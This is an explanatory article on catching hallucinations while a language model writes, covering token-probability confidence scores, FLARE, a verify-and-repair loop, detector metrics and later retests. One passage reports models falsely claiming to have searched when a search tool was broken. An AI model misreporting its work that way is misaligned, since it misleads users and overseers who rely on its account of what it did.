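# Detecting hallucinated sentences during generation: low-confidence flagging and external verification

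## What does it mean to check a model's sentences while it writes?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time by predicting what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Most of what they write is correct, but some of it is false, and the false sentences read as smoothly as the true ones. People usually call these errors hallucinations.

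One way to catch hallucinations is to check the text as the model writes it. A program gives each new sentence a confidence score, which should be higher when the sentence is more likely to be correct. Before the model continues, the program checks low-scoring sentences against outside sources, such as web pages, and corrects any that fail. Researchers were building such systems by 2023.

### From raw scores to words

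Engineers call the pieces of text tokens. A token can be a common word, part of a longer word, a number or a punctuation mark. A model has a fixed vocabulary of them, often a hundred thousand or more, and at every step it computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, its probability is

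$p_i = \exp(z_i) / \sum_j \exp(z_j)$

The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes the values add up to 1.

Suppose a model has written "The Glenfinnan Viaduct, a railway bridge in the Scottish Highlands, has 21 arches and opened in" and the next word should be a year. To keep the arithmetic short, this example treats each year as a single token and assumes that only three have logits high enough to matter: 2.2 for 1911, 2.0 for 1901 and 1.0 for 1898. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 47%, 39% and 14%. The software picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation with the longer text as input.

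The viaduct opened in 1901, but this imaginary model would be more likely to write 1911 than any other year. The finished sentence wouldn't show readers how easily the model could have written a different year, but the 47% does. That figure is the token probability, which is the probability the model gave to a token when it produced it. Recording it takes little extra computation because the model has to calculate it anyway. However, it measures how likely the word was as a continuation, which is not quite the same as how likely the statement is to be true. For example, a model may split its probability between "railway bridge" and "rail bridge" when no fact is in doubt.

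### What counts as a hallucination

OpenAI defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". For checking against sources, a slightly wider definition works better, one that includes any statement by a model that is false or that the relevant evidence does not support.

Verification compares a claim with evidence from outside the model and can end in any of three verdicts: supported, contradicted or not enough evidence. Any decent history of the line would contradict "opened in 1911" and give the correct date. But suppose the model had added that the foreman planted a rowan tree beside the northern pier on opening day. That may be true, but a checker that finds no record either way can only return "not enough evidence", and whoever runs the system has to decide whether to allow such details.

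Research papers often make a different distinction. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) call hallucinations "intrinsic" if they contradict the user's prompt and "extrinsic" if they contradict the training data or external reality. In their intrinsic example, DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK and answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The correct answer is 1, which can be checked without an outside source. External verification mostly helps with extrinsic errors.

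### The loop on one sentence

With the viaduct sentence, the whole procedure runs like this:

1. The model writes the sentence, ending "opened in 1911", and pauses at the full stop.
2. A checking program scores it. A simple rule is to take the lowest token probability among the words that carry facts, here 47%.
3. The program compares the score with a threshold that its designers set beforehand, say 60%. Since 47% is lower, it flags the sentence, which means marking it for checking.
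4. The program searches for the viaduct's opening date, finds a page that gives 1901, and returns the verdict "contradicted".
5. The model repairs the sentence by changing the year. Had the search found nothing, it could have weakened the claim or dropped it. Some systems instead replace the sentence with another candidate.
6. The model continues, with the corrected sentence as part of its input.

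A sentence that scores above the threshold skips steps 4 and 5. This avoids most of the searching, but false sentences with high scores remain unchecked.

Sentences are checked before the answer is complete because everything the model has written feeds into what it writes next. If 1911 is left in place, the following sentence might well put George V on the throne when the first train crossed. Researchers use the term "snowballing" for the way an early error makes later errors in the same answer more likely.

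The checking program has to run the search in step 4 itself, since a model can falsely report having looked something up. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, includes a test in which the task would normally need a web search but the search tool is broken. At maximum reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed to acknowledge this in its final message ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra did. That is a large improvement, but a program that runs its own search doesn't need to rely on the model's account.

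### Sentence, claim or named entity

The loop above stops at the end of each sentence, which is convenient because software can easily find that point, the sentence usually states something complete enough to look up, and the model has not yet written anything that depends on it.

A sentence is often too large a unit to judge as true or false. The one about the viaduct contains at least four claims, or separately checkable statements: that the structure is a railway bridge, that it stands in the Scottish Highlands, that it has 21 arches, and that it opened in 1911. Three are true. Marking the whole sentence "false" is strictly correct but doesn't show which claim to fix, and a system that deletes the sentence also loses the three true claims.

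Scores have the same problem. Suppose the sentence has 20 tokens, of which 19 have a probability of 95% and the year has 47%. The geometric mean, the usual average for probabilities, is about 92%. A program that checked only this average would let the sentence pass.

Splitting the sentence into claims solves much of this, but it usually takes another call to a language model, and each claim has to make sense by itself. For example, "It opened in 1911" is useless as a search query until "it" is replaced with "the Glenfinnan Viaduct".

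Named entities are smaller still. They include people, places and organisations, and checking systems often add dates and numbers. They are useful for locating low confidence because factual errors are often in a name or a year. But an entity such as 1911 is neither true nor false until a claim connects it to the bridge. A sentence can also be wrong when all its entities are right, as when it says the engineer "designed" a bridge that the engineer only built. Practical systems therefore tend to combine the units, pausing at each sentence, checking the model's confidence in the entities and sending claims to a search engine.

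### How to measure a detector

A detector here is anything that sorts sentences into suspect and acceptable. Imagine that one reads 1,000 sentences, of which 100 are false.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False sentences | 70 | 30 (misses) | 100 |
| Correct sentences | 90 (false alarms) | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of false sentences that the detector flags, here 70 out of 100, or 70%. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are false, here 70 out of 160, or about 44%. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct sentences that the detector flags, here 90 out of 900, or 10%.

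Precision depends heavily on how common errors are. If the same detector checks the output of a better model, with only 20 false sentences in 1,000, and its recall and false-alarm rate stay the same, it flags 14 false sentences and 98 correct ones. Precision drops from 44% to 12.5%, which means seven in eight flags send a correct sentence off for checking. Precision figures measured on error-prone models from 2023 may therefore be too high for models that make fewer errors.

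All three numbers also change with the threshold. A stricter threshold catches more errors but also stops more correct sentences. To compare scoring methods without choosing a threshold, researchers plot recall against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold and measure the area under the curve, called AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen false sentence has a lower confidence score than a randomly chosen correct one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect ranking. If two false sentences score 0.3 and 0.6 and three correct ones score 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, then five of the six possible pairs are in the right order, and the AUROC is 0.83. AUROC doesn't account for how rare errors are, so a method with a good AUROC can still have precision as low as in the example above.

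A confidence score is well calibrated if about 80% of the sentences with a score of 0.8 are correct, and likewise for other values. A score can rank every correct sentence above every incorrect one and still be badly calibrated, for instance if every value is too high by the same amount.

### Why models still get facts wrong

Kalai and colleagues argue in a 2026 *Nature* paper that language models would produce falsehoods even if their training text contained no errors. Their argument concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns the statistical patterns of a huge body of text.

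They divide all plausible strings of text into a set of valid ones, $V$, and a set of errors, $E$. The model's error rate, $err$, is the probability that it generates something from $E$. Next they set up a yes/no test. Half of the test strings are valid ones from the training distribution, the other half are random errors, and the task is to say which are valid. Any language model can serve as a contestant: count its answer as "valid" whenever it gives the string a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. Writing $err_{iiv}$ for the share of strings it misclassifies ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), they prove that

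$err \geq 2 \cdot err_{iiv} - |V|/|E| - \delta$

A model that does badly at telling valid statements from invalid ones must also generate errors, at roughly twice its misclassification rate minus two corrections, $|V|/|E|$ and $\delta$. $|V|/|E|$ is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates for each correct one. $\delta$ measures a form of miscalibration, the gap between the probability the model places on strings above the threshold and the probability the training data places on them. Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small because a model with a large gap could improve its training score just by rescaling those probabilities.

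This also applies to facts with no pattern behind them. A model can learn the regularities of spelling, but it can't work out a person's date of birth from their name. If the date is missing from the training data, the model has no basis for telling the right date from the wrong ones. For dates that appear once, the proof uses an old statistical estimate, in which the share of items that appear exactly once in a sample indicates how much the sample has missed. The hallucination rate after pretraining should therefore be at least the fraction of facts that appear only once. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a base model (one that has had pretraining only) should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

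This does not make hallucination unavoidable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model which always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, and later training could in principle teach a model to answer that way where it should. They argue that this has not fully happened because of how developers grade models. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, while abstaining earns nothing. This argument about incentives is less rigorous than the theorem, but it fits OpenAI's comparison of two models with similar accuracy on the same questions. One had an error rate of 75%, while the other's was 26% because it often declined to answer.

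When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 to give Adam Kalai's birthday only if known, it gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. A confidence score can detect this kind of error because the model spreads probability thinly over many dates.

### How often current models are wrong

Measured error rates depend heavily on the questions asked and on whether one counts claims or responses. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the 2025 system card for GPT-5, covers ordinary ChatGPT use with web access. For GPT-4o, an older model, 12.9% of claims were incorrect and 20.6% of responses had at least one major incorrect claim. For GPT-5 in its reasoning mode, the figures were 4.5% and 4.8%. These GPT-5 responses averaged between seven and eight claims, so if errors were independent, nearly three in ten responses would have contained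 at least one. Since only 4.8% contained a major one, most of the wrong claims must have been minor or concentrated in a few responses.

Models have improved since then. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that, on an internal test of financial, medical and legal prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol gave responses with at least one factual error 68% less often than GPT-5.5 Instant.

OpenAI tested the GPT-6 family, released that September, on conversations in which people had reported a factual error by an earlier model. It checked whether the new model made any error and whether it repeated the reported one. GPT-6 Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both counts, especially at settings that allow little reasoning time. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol makes about half as many mistakes as its predecessor on this kind of test, according to *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026),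 a news report on the release. OpenAI cautions that it chose these conversations because they are prone to hallucination, so error rates on them are much higher than in everyday use.

Strong models still get hard questions wrong fairly often. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for the spring 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, includes results on a difficult factual test called 100Q-Hard. The model answered 60.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 41% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, and was unsure on 12.9%. If all the remaining answers were wrong, its error rate was about 27%.

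## How does the original flag, check and repair loop work?

Two systems from 2023 set the pattern for checking a model's text while the model is writing. In May, *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced FLARE, which searches for documents whenever the model gives a low probability to any token of its next sentence, then has the model rewrite the sentence. In July, *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (Varshney, Yao and colleagues, 2023) described a system that changes a sentence only after deciding that it is wrong. Both papers used text-davinci-003, an OpenAI GPT-3.5 model that returned token probabilities along with its text.

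### One sentence about Rick Mahler

Varshney and colleagues explain their system with a model-written article about Rick Mahler, who pitched in Major League Baseball from 1979 to 1991. In the first sentence, the model calls him a Major League Baseball pitcher "who was born in 1953 in Jupiter, Florida". The year is right, but Mahler was born in Austin, Texas, and died in Jupiter in 2005.

The program pauses at the end of the sentence and asks the model to list the important phrases, called concepts. Here they are "Major League Baseball", "pitcher", "1953" and "Jupiter, Florida". The researchers also tried ready-made software for this step, but a named-entity tool missed words such as "physician", and a keyword tool returned unimportant words such as "born" and "grew". Asking the model worked better and needed no extra software. The average sentence in their test articles had about 19 words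 and 3.3 concepts.

Next, the program gives each concept a confidence score equal to the lowest probability among its tokens. An average could hide a low probability. If a model is unsure who the US president is, "Joe" may get a low probability, but once the model has written "Joe", "Biden" gets a high one and raises the average. Using the lowest probability also worked best of the three scoring rules tested.

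In the Mahler example, "1953" and "Jupiter, Florida" get low scores, and the other two concepts go unchecked. The model writes a yes-or-no question for each doubtful concept: "Was Rick Mahler born in 1953?" and "Was Rick Mahler born in Jupiter, Florida?" An open question such as "Where was Mahler born?" would also work, but the program would have to compare the answer with the sentence.

The program sends each question to Bing, puts the results into a new prompt, and asks the model to answer from them. The model answers yes to the question about 1953 and no to the question about Jupiter. It caught far fewer errors when it answered from memory, without a search.

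If the answer is "no", the model receives the search results and an instruction to fix whatever the evidence doesn't support. It rewrites the sentence with "Austin, Texas" in place of "Jupiter, Florida". The program then adds the corrected sentence to the prompt, so the model has the right birthplace in its input when it writes the second sentence. Repairing each sentence before writing the next matters because, in the researchers' data, false sentences were more common after earlier false sentences.

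If the program checks both doubtful concepts, this one sentence takes seven model calls (one to draft it, one to list concepts, two to write questions, two to answer them and one for the repair) and two searches. To save work, the program starts with the least certain concept and repairs the sentence at the first "no". It never checks the remaining concepts, although the repair may happen to fix them. In the paper's list of successful repairs, the draft of another sentence about Mahler gave his birthplace as San Diego and his birth year as 1956. A single rewrite corrected these to Austin and 1953 and added the day and month, August 5.

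The model must answer yes or no, with no option for "not enough evidence", even when the search results don't mention the detail it is checking. The repair instruction also covers anything the model can't verify from the evidence, so the system may delete or replace a true detail just because Bing didn't find it.

The confidence step is optional. For models that don't reveal token probabilities, the researchers suggest sending every concept to the search engine, or only those picked by a rule of thumb.

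### From 47.5% to 14.5%

For the main test, Varshney and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write articles on 150 topics, including athletes, bands, elections and television shows. They chose topics with long Wikipedia articles to avoid obscure ones. Then they labelled the first five sentences of each generated article by hand, 750 sentences in all. They counted a sentence as hallucinated if it contained any false detail or if they could find no evidence for or against it.

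The loop cut the share of GPT-3.5's sentences that contained hallucinations from 47.5% to 14.5%, or from about 356 sentences to about 109. Every type of error tracked became less common, including wrong dates, wrong numbers and claims with no evidence.

That drop is too large to be due to chance, but the people who built the system also labelled its output. The test also compared a model without a search tool to a system with one, so it can't separate the benefit of checking each sentence from the benefit of having search results. The value of the confidence step is even less clear, because the researchers don't report the threshold used in this test or how many concepts went unchecked. A 2026 model also makes far fewer errors in ordinary use than the model tested, so a loop like this would have much less to remove.

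In a second test, Vicuna-13B, a small open model, carried out every language step of the loop. Its hallucination rate fell from 56% to 18%, but the test covered only 10 topics, and the drop was from 28 hallucinated sentences to 9.

The comparison with plain search used 50 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark of "multi-hop" questions, which require combining several facts. One question is where the mortgage company founded by Dan Gilbert has its headquarters. To answer, the model has to identify Quicken Loans and then give its city, Detroit. The researchers had the model write one step per sentence so that the loop could check the company before the model moved on to the city.

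| Method | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 54% |
| GPT-3.5 with worked examples in the prompt | 50% |
| GPT-3.5 with search results for the question | 38% |
| The full loop | 26% |

Search results alone account for more than half of the improvement. The loop adds another six correct answers, but with only 50 questions, that difference could be due to chance.

### Questions with a false premise

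The researchers also adapted the loop to questions with false premises, such as "Why are golf balls bigger than basketballs?" They collected 50 that GPT-3.5 had answered wrongly. For this one, it had answered that golf balls are bigger because they have to travel farther.

Here the system checks the question before the model answers it. It searches the web with the question, asks the model whether the question's assumptions are correct, and has the model rewrite the question if they aren't. For example, if a question assumes that golf balls are larger than basketballs, the model rewrites it to assume they are smaller. The model then answers the new question. This check doesn't use token probabilities.

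GPT-3.5 answered 24% of the questions correctly when it simply received the search results, and 76% with the rewriting step. Some rewrites strayed from the original question. For example, a question about why tigers' eggs are bigger than chickens' eggs became one about why some breeds of chicken lay larger eggs than others. In a matching set of questions with true premises, the system reworded six without changing their meaning.

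The researchers picked only questions that GPT-3.5 had failed, so its unaided score was zero by design. The 76% therefore doesn't indicate how well the system would do on the questions people normally ask. The gap between 24% and 76% still shows that a model can have the right evidence in its input and accept a question's false premise anyway.

### FLARE searches with the sentence the model is about to write

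Jiang and colleagues set out to address a problem with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means searching for documents and putting them in the model's input. Most RAG systems at the time searched once, using the user's request as the query. That works for a short factual question, but no one can tell in advance which details a long summary will need. If the summary is about Joe Biden, for example, a search for his name may not return anything about his education or the date he announced his campaign.

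FLARE, short for Forward-Looking Active REtrieval, searches again during the answer. It uses the model's next sentence as the clue to what information is needed:

1. The program searches with the user's request, and the model drafts its first sentence with the results in its input.
2. For each later sentence, the model writes a draft without any documents.
3. If every token in the draft has a probability at or above a threshold, the program accepts the draft.
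4. Otherwise it turns the draft into a search query, puts the documents it finds in front of the user's request, and has the model write the sentence again.
5. At the next search, new documents replace the old ones, which keeps the input short.

In symbols, let $x$ be the user's request, $y_{<t}$ the text so far, $\hat{s}_t$ the draft of the next sentence, $\theta$ the threshold, and $D_{q_t}$ the documents that query $q_t$ finds. The sentence that goes into the answer is

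$y_t = \hat{s}_t$ if all tokens of $\hat{s}_t$ have probability $\geq \theta$

$y_t = LM([D_{q_t}, x, y_{<t}])$ otherwise

where $LM$ is the model's output for the input in brackets. With $\theta = 0$ the program never searches after the start, and with $\theta = 1$ it searches at practically every sentence. The researchers chose 0.8 for three of their datasets and 0.4 for the fourth, based on trial runs with separate questions.

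Searching with the draft sentence can retrieve the wrong pages if the draft contains an error. If the model writes that Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania, when he attended the University of Delaware, a search with that sentence may well return pages about Pennsylvania. FLARE has two ways to avoid this. It can mask the draft by deleting every token whose probability is below a second threshold, $\beta$, and search with the rest. Or it can have another model, gpt-3.5-turbo, write a question for each low-probability phrase, such as "Which university did Joe Biden attend?" The two methods worked about equally well. On a set of multi-hop questions, masking at $\beta = 0.4$ raised the share of exactly correct answers from 48.8% to 51.0%.

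Jiang and colleagues also tried a version in which the model triggers searches itself by writing search commands into its text. It reached only 42.4% on the same questions. They had to adjust the model's output probabilities by hand because the model tended to search too rarely, but too many searches disrupted the answer.

### FLARE's scores and how often it searched

The researchers used four datasets, with 500 examples from each except StrategyQA, which had 229. They ran ASQA a second time with a hint about what makes each question ambiguous.

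| Dataset | Task | No search | One search | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | Questions that need two facts | 28.2 | 39.4 | 51.0 |
| StrategyQA | Yes/no questions on common sense | 72.9 | 68.6 | 77.3 |
| ASQA | Long answers to ambiguous questions | 33.8 | 40.0 | 41.3 |
| ASQA with hint | The same, with the ambiguity pointed out | 40.1 | 43.2 | 46.2 |
| WikiAsp | Summaries based on the open web | 47.1 | 52.4 | 53.4 |

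For WikiAsp the score is UniEval, an automatic measure of factual consistency. The others are percentages of exact matches with the reference answers.

FLARE has the best score in every row, but its lead over a single search ranges from nearly 12 points on 2WikiMultihopQA to one point on WikiAsp. On StrategyQA, which has questions such as whether a pear would sink in water, the model did worse with a single search than with none. With FLARE, it answered ten more questions correctly than with no search.

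Most of the gain on 2WikiMultihopQA seems to come from using the draft of the next sentence as the search query. In a separate experiment, the program searched at every sentence, regardless of confidence. When it used the previous sentence as the query, the model got 39.0% of answers exactly right, about the same as with a single search. When it used the draft of the next sentence, the model got 48.8%, more than nine points higher than with a single search.

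The threshold mainly helps to avoid unnecessary searches. The researchers moved $\theta$ from 0 to 1 to vary the share of sentences that triggered a search. On 2WikiMultihopQA, scores stopped improving once this share passed 60%. On StrategyQA, they fell once it passed 50%, probably because irrelevant documents distracted the model. Across all the tasks, searching for 40% to 80% of sentences usually gave good results. Even at its best setting, FLARE often searched for about half of what the model wrote.

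Two other datasets, Wizard of Wikipedia and ELI5, showed no significant gain. Replies in the Wizard of Wikipedia conversations are about 20 tokens long, so there is little need for several searches. On ELI5, whose open-ended questions call for in-depth answers, a single search didn't help either.

### Judging a sentence or just rewriting it

FLARE would handle the Mahler sentence differently. If "Jupiter, Florida" had a low probability, the program would mask it, search with the rest of the sentence, and have the model rewrite the sentence with the retrieved documents in its input. The new version might well have "Austin, Texas", but the program would never have checked whether Mahler was born in Jupiter.

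With masking, FLARE needs only two model calls and one search for a flagged sentence, compared with up to seven calls and two searches in Varshney and colleagues' July system. But FLARE doesn't judge whether the flagged sentence is true, so it also rewrites correct sentences that happened to contain an unlikely word, and may make them worse. Varshney and colleagues' system leaves a sentence unchanged if the check returns "yes" for every doubtful concept. FLARE also can't warn the reader about a claim that it failed to confirm.

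The two systems also measure confidence on different parts of the sentence. FLARE applies its threshold to every token, so it can run a search just because the model's probability is split between "railway bridge" and "rail bridge". The other system scores only the concepts, which avoids only some of these searches, since a concept can itself have several correct wordings. Neither system checks the new sentence before moving on.

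The published results are not a sound basis for ranking the two methods, because Jiang and colleagues mostly scored final answers, while Varshney and colleagues counted false sentences in articles. Both groups tested multi-hop questions, their only overlap, but used different datasets.

### FLARE did worse on other models

Other researchers have since run FLARE on newer or smaller models, and a single search usually beat it.

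*DRAGIN* (Su, Tang and colleagues, 2024) tested FLARE with three open models on four datasets. FLARE lost to a single search in 11 of the 12 combinations and won the other by 0.1 percentage points. *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) tested it on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. It beat a single search on two of six datasets, including 2WikiMultihopQA, where the original gain had been largest. *QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested it with three sizes of the open model OLMo-2 on two datasets, and it lost all six comparisons. Across the three papers, FLARE won 3 of 24 comparisons.

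Su and colleagues traced the problem to the trigger. They gave several methods the same query rule, so that only the timing of the searches differed, and tested them on a reading comprehension dataset with Llama 2 13B. FLARE's timing led to 12.8% exact matches, against 17.1% for searching at every sentence. When they fixed the timing and varied the query instead, FLARE's masked sentence came second of five methods, behind the one Su and colleagues proposed. Moskvoretskii and colleagues measured how well FLARE's trigger predicted whether the model could answer a question without help. Its AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.62, where 0.5 is chance.

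These results are a serious problem for the confidence step, but the way the retests were done may partly explain them. Su's group and Min's group both used FLARE as a baseline for rival systems of their own. The versions of FLARE also differ. *SeaKR* (2024), which introduces another rival, uses a rebuilt FLARE because the original did not support complex questions. In the tests by Su and colleagues on Llama 2 7B, FLARE searched about once per question, while the method that searched at every sentence did so about four times. FLARE therefore searched for roughly a quarter of the sentences, well below the 40% to 80% that had worked in the original study. The confidence threshold has to suit the model, and the thresholds used in the retests may not have suited theirs.

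### Which later systems kept the confidence step

DRAGIN, the system that Su and colleagues built, keeps the trigger and tries to make it more selective. It gives each token a score

$S(t_i) = H_i \cdot a_{max}(i) \cdot s_i$

and searches if any score is above a threshold. $H_i$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities at that point, which is high when the model spreads them over many tokens. $a_{max}(i)$ is the strongest attention that any later token pays to this one, a rough sign of how much the following text depends on it. $s_i$ is 0 for common words such as "the" and 1 for all others, so hesitation over a "the" can no longer start a search. In the group's own tests DRAGIN beat a single search in 10 of 12 combinations. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found it ahead on four of six datasets, but Min and colleagues on none of their six.

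*Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) instead criticizes DRAGIN for starting its search only after uncertainty has appeared in the text.

Other systems use different signals to decide when to search. SeaKR estimates uncertainty from the model's internal activations. Self-RAG, which SeaKR uses as a baseline, trains the model on examples written by GPT-4 to output a special token indicating whether it needs a search. This resembles the version of FLARE in which the model generates its own search requests, except that FLARE uses a prompt instead of training.

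Confidence may be more useful for a simpler decision, made once per question, about whether to search at all. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used 27 standard uncertainty measures this way. Each question needed at most two model calls and one search, while FLARE averaged between two and five model calls. On questions that need only one fact, the best simple measures did about as well as the elaborate systems or better. On 2WikiMultihopQA, however, the best simple measure got 38.4% correct, compared with 42.4% for FLARE and 45.6% for DRAGIN.

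EVER (Kang, Ni and Yao, November 2023) drops the confidence filter and keeps nearly everything else from the July design. It checks every factual concept in every sentence, adds the verdict "not enough information", which the July design lacked, and checks each sentence again after repairing it. If a sentence in a long answer still contains something that the evidence doesn't support, EVER marks that sentence "not sure".

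Kang's group tested EVER on 183 biographies using FActScore, which measures the share of an answer's small factual claims that a reference source supports. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 71.8% alone and 94.5% with EVER. But adding search results to the prompt before the model started writing, without EVER, raised the score to 92.7%, and using both raised it to 95.8%. Llama 2 7B, a weaker model, scored 79.4% with search results alone and 86.4% with both. Checking each sentence therefore added about seven points over search results alone for the weaker model and three for the stronger one.

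*Evolve* (2026) describes a system for small models that does all its searching before the model starts writing. The model then writes the whole answer in one pass, with no confidence trigger.

QuCo-RAG still checks each sentence, but Min and colleagues replaced the model's confidence with counts from training data because they were worried about confident errors. In one of their examples, DRAGIN's measure showed little uncertainty about the wrong name for a film's director and a lot about "II", which the model had copied from the question. QuCo-RAG extracts pairs of names from each new sentence and looks them up in the text used to train OLMo-2, which contains about 4 trillion tokens. If two names never occur within the same 1,000-token stretch, the program searches for evidence and has the model rewrite the sentence. It also searches before the model starts writing if the names in the question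 are rare.

On OLMo-2, this method beat the best competing one by 5 to 12 percentage points in all six tests. The same counts also helped models with undisclosed training data. GPT-5-chat, for example, gained 8.7 points on 2WikiMultihopQA.

Min and colleagues acknowledge that two names can appear together even when a claim linking them is false. For example, biographies of Rick Mahler mention Jupiter, Florida, because he died there, so a program that only counted shared appearances would probably accept the false claim that he was born there.

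## How is a sentence's confidence measured, and which measures work?

FLARE and the July 2023 system both compute confidence from token probabilities, and the later retests suggest that this trigger was FLARE's weak point. Other methods compare several answers from the same model, ask the model how sure it is, or read its internal activations with a small classifier called a probe. Comparing answers and asking for a rating require only the ability to prompt the model. Token probabilities have to come from whoever runs the model, and probes need access to the activations, which for most people means using a model they can download.

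### One doubtful token in a sentence of eight

Suppose a user asks about an imaginary clockmaker, Ellen Tarrant, and the model writes "In 1887 Tarrant built the town clock." Its tokens have these probabilities:

| In | 1887 | Tarrant | built | the | town | clock | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 98% | 85% | 97% | 80% | 96% | 99% |

Only the year is in serious doubt. For a sentence with token probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, there are three common ways to get a single score:

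mean: $(p_1 + \dots + p_n)/n$ = 84%

geometric mean: $(p_1 \times \dots \times p_n)^{1/n}$ = 80%

minimum: $\min(p_1, \dots, p_n)$ = 30%

If the year had a probability of 90% instead, the scores would be 92%, 92% and 80%. So when the model goes from fairly sure of the year to mostly guessing, the mean drops by 8 points, the geometric mean by 12 and the minimum by 50. With a threshold of 60%, only the minimum flags the sentence. (Many papers report perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean and so ranks sentences in the same order, reversed.)

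The minimum also falls when probability is split between equally suitable words, such as "built" and "made". Scoring only the concepts, as Varshney and colleagues did, avoids some of these misleading low scores. In this example, the concepts would be "1887", "Tarrant" and "town clock".

The area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall for every possible threshold, was 0.568 with all tokens and 0.623 with concept tokens. A random ranking would score about 0.47, because its area equals the share of false sentences and GPT-3.5 got about 47% of these sentences wrong. The better score was therefore about 0.15 above chance, out of a possible 0.53. A concept's probability score was also only about 0.15 lower, on average, when the model was hallucinating about it.

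### Averaging over two neighbouring words

Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Lowest Span Confidence*, proposed a compromise between averaging everything and trusting one token. Their program joins tokens into words, gives each word $k$ the mean probability of its tokens, $q_k$, averages each pair of neighbouring words, and keeps the lowest pair:

$C = \min_k \, (q_k + q_{k+1})/2$

In the clock sentence, the lowest pair is "In 1887", at 60%. A single low-confidence word among high-confidence ones lowers this score less than it lowers the minimum, but two low-confidence words in a row still give a low score.

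The new score had an average AUROC of 0.80 across four question-answering datasets and four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. That was nearly 5 points above the minimum and 18 above perplexity. An automatic comparison with a reference answer determined whether each answer was correct.

The results were much weaker with human labels. On 899 responses from RAGTruth, a dataset of text written from source material, Lowest Span Confidence had an AUROC of 0.59. Perplexity had 0.47 and the minimum 0.43, both worse than chance. On FELM, a set of 847 open-ended responses, Lowest Span Confidence had about 0.60, and two scores that use the probabilities of the whole vocabulary did somewhat better, at 0.63 and 0.65.

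These tests scored whole responses, and a long response nearly always contains an unlikely word, whether or not it contains an error. This should be less of a problem for a loop that scores one sentence at a time.

The definition also counts punctuation as part of the word it touches. If the clock sentence ended "in 1887." with the same probabilities, the full stop would raise the year's score to about 65% and the pair's to 77%. The same doubtful year would then look much safer at the end of the sentence than near the start, even though errors are most common at the end in at least one large dataset.

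### Token scores that take account of context

Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) built that dataset, HalluEntity, from 157 biographies written by ChatGPT and described it in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* They started from short claims already labelled true or false, had GPT-4o match each claim to the words it came from, and checked the result by hand. For example, "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia" contains a correct date and a false birthplace. The dataset has 18,785 labelled entities, 15% of them false. "Entity" is used loosely and includes ordinary words such as "he". Of the words in the first six positions of a sentence, 9% were hallucinated, compared with 36% in the last six.

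The researchers compared five token scores, averaging each over an entity's tokens. For all five, a higher score means more doubt. The results below use probabilities from Llama 3 8B, with precision and recall at the threshold that maximizes F1 (their harmonic mean).

| Score | Formula for token $i$ | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | $-\log p_i$ | 0.57 | 18% | 74% |
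| Entropy | $-\sum_v p(v) \log p(v)$ | 0.57 | 17% | 86% |
| Claim-Conditioned Probability | $-\log \, [P_{same} / (P_{same} + P_{contra})]$ | 0.57 | 15% | 100% |
| SAR | $-\log p_i \cdot R_i$ | 0.67 | 26% | 51% |
| Focus | $k_i \, (h_i + 0.9 \, c_i)$ | 0.78 | 38% | 66% |

Entropy adds up over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, so it needs more than the probability of the chosen token.

Claim-Conditioned Probability is meant to fix the "railway bridge" problem. An entailment model, which judges whether one text supports or contradicts another, sorts the ten most likely alternatives to a token. $P_{same}$ is the total probability of the alternatives that keep the meaning, and $P_{contra}$ is the total for those that contradict it. Probability split between "railway" and "rail" then doesn't count as uncertainty, but probability split between 1911 and 1901 does. The method didn't work here. It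 reached its best F1 by flagging every entity, so its precision equals the share of entities that are false.

SAR multiplies each token's likelihood score by $R_i$, which measures how much deleting the token changes the sentence's meaning. This can give too little weight to words in names. For example, deleting "Cruz" from "Santa Cruz" barely changes the measured meaning.

Focus did best, although 62% of its flags were on correct entities. It sets $k_i$ to 1 for keywords and 0 for everything else, much as Varshney's group kept only the concepts. The term $h_i$ combines likelihood and entropy after adjusting for how rare each word is, and $c_i$ adds uncertainty from earlier tokens that the current one attends to. An uncertain birthplace can therefore raise the score of a later statement that depends on it.

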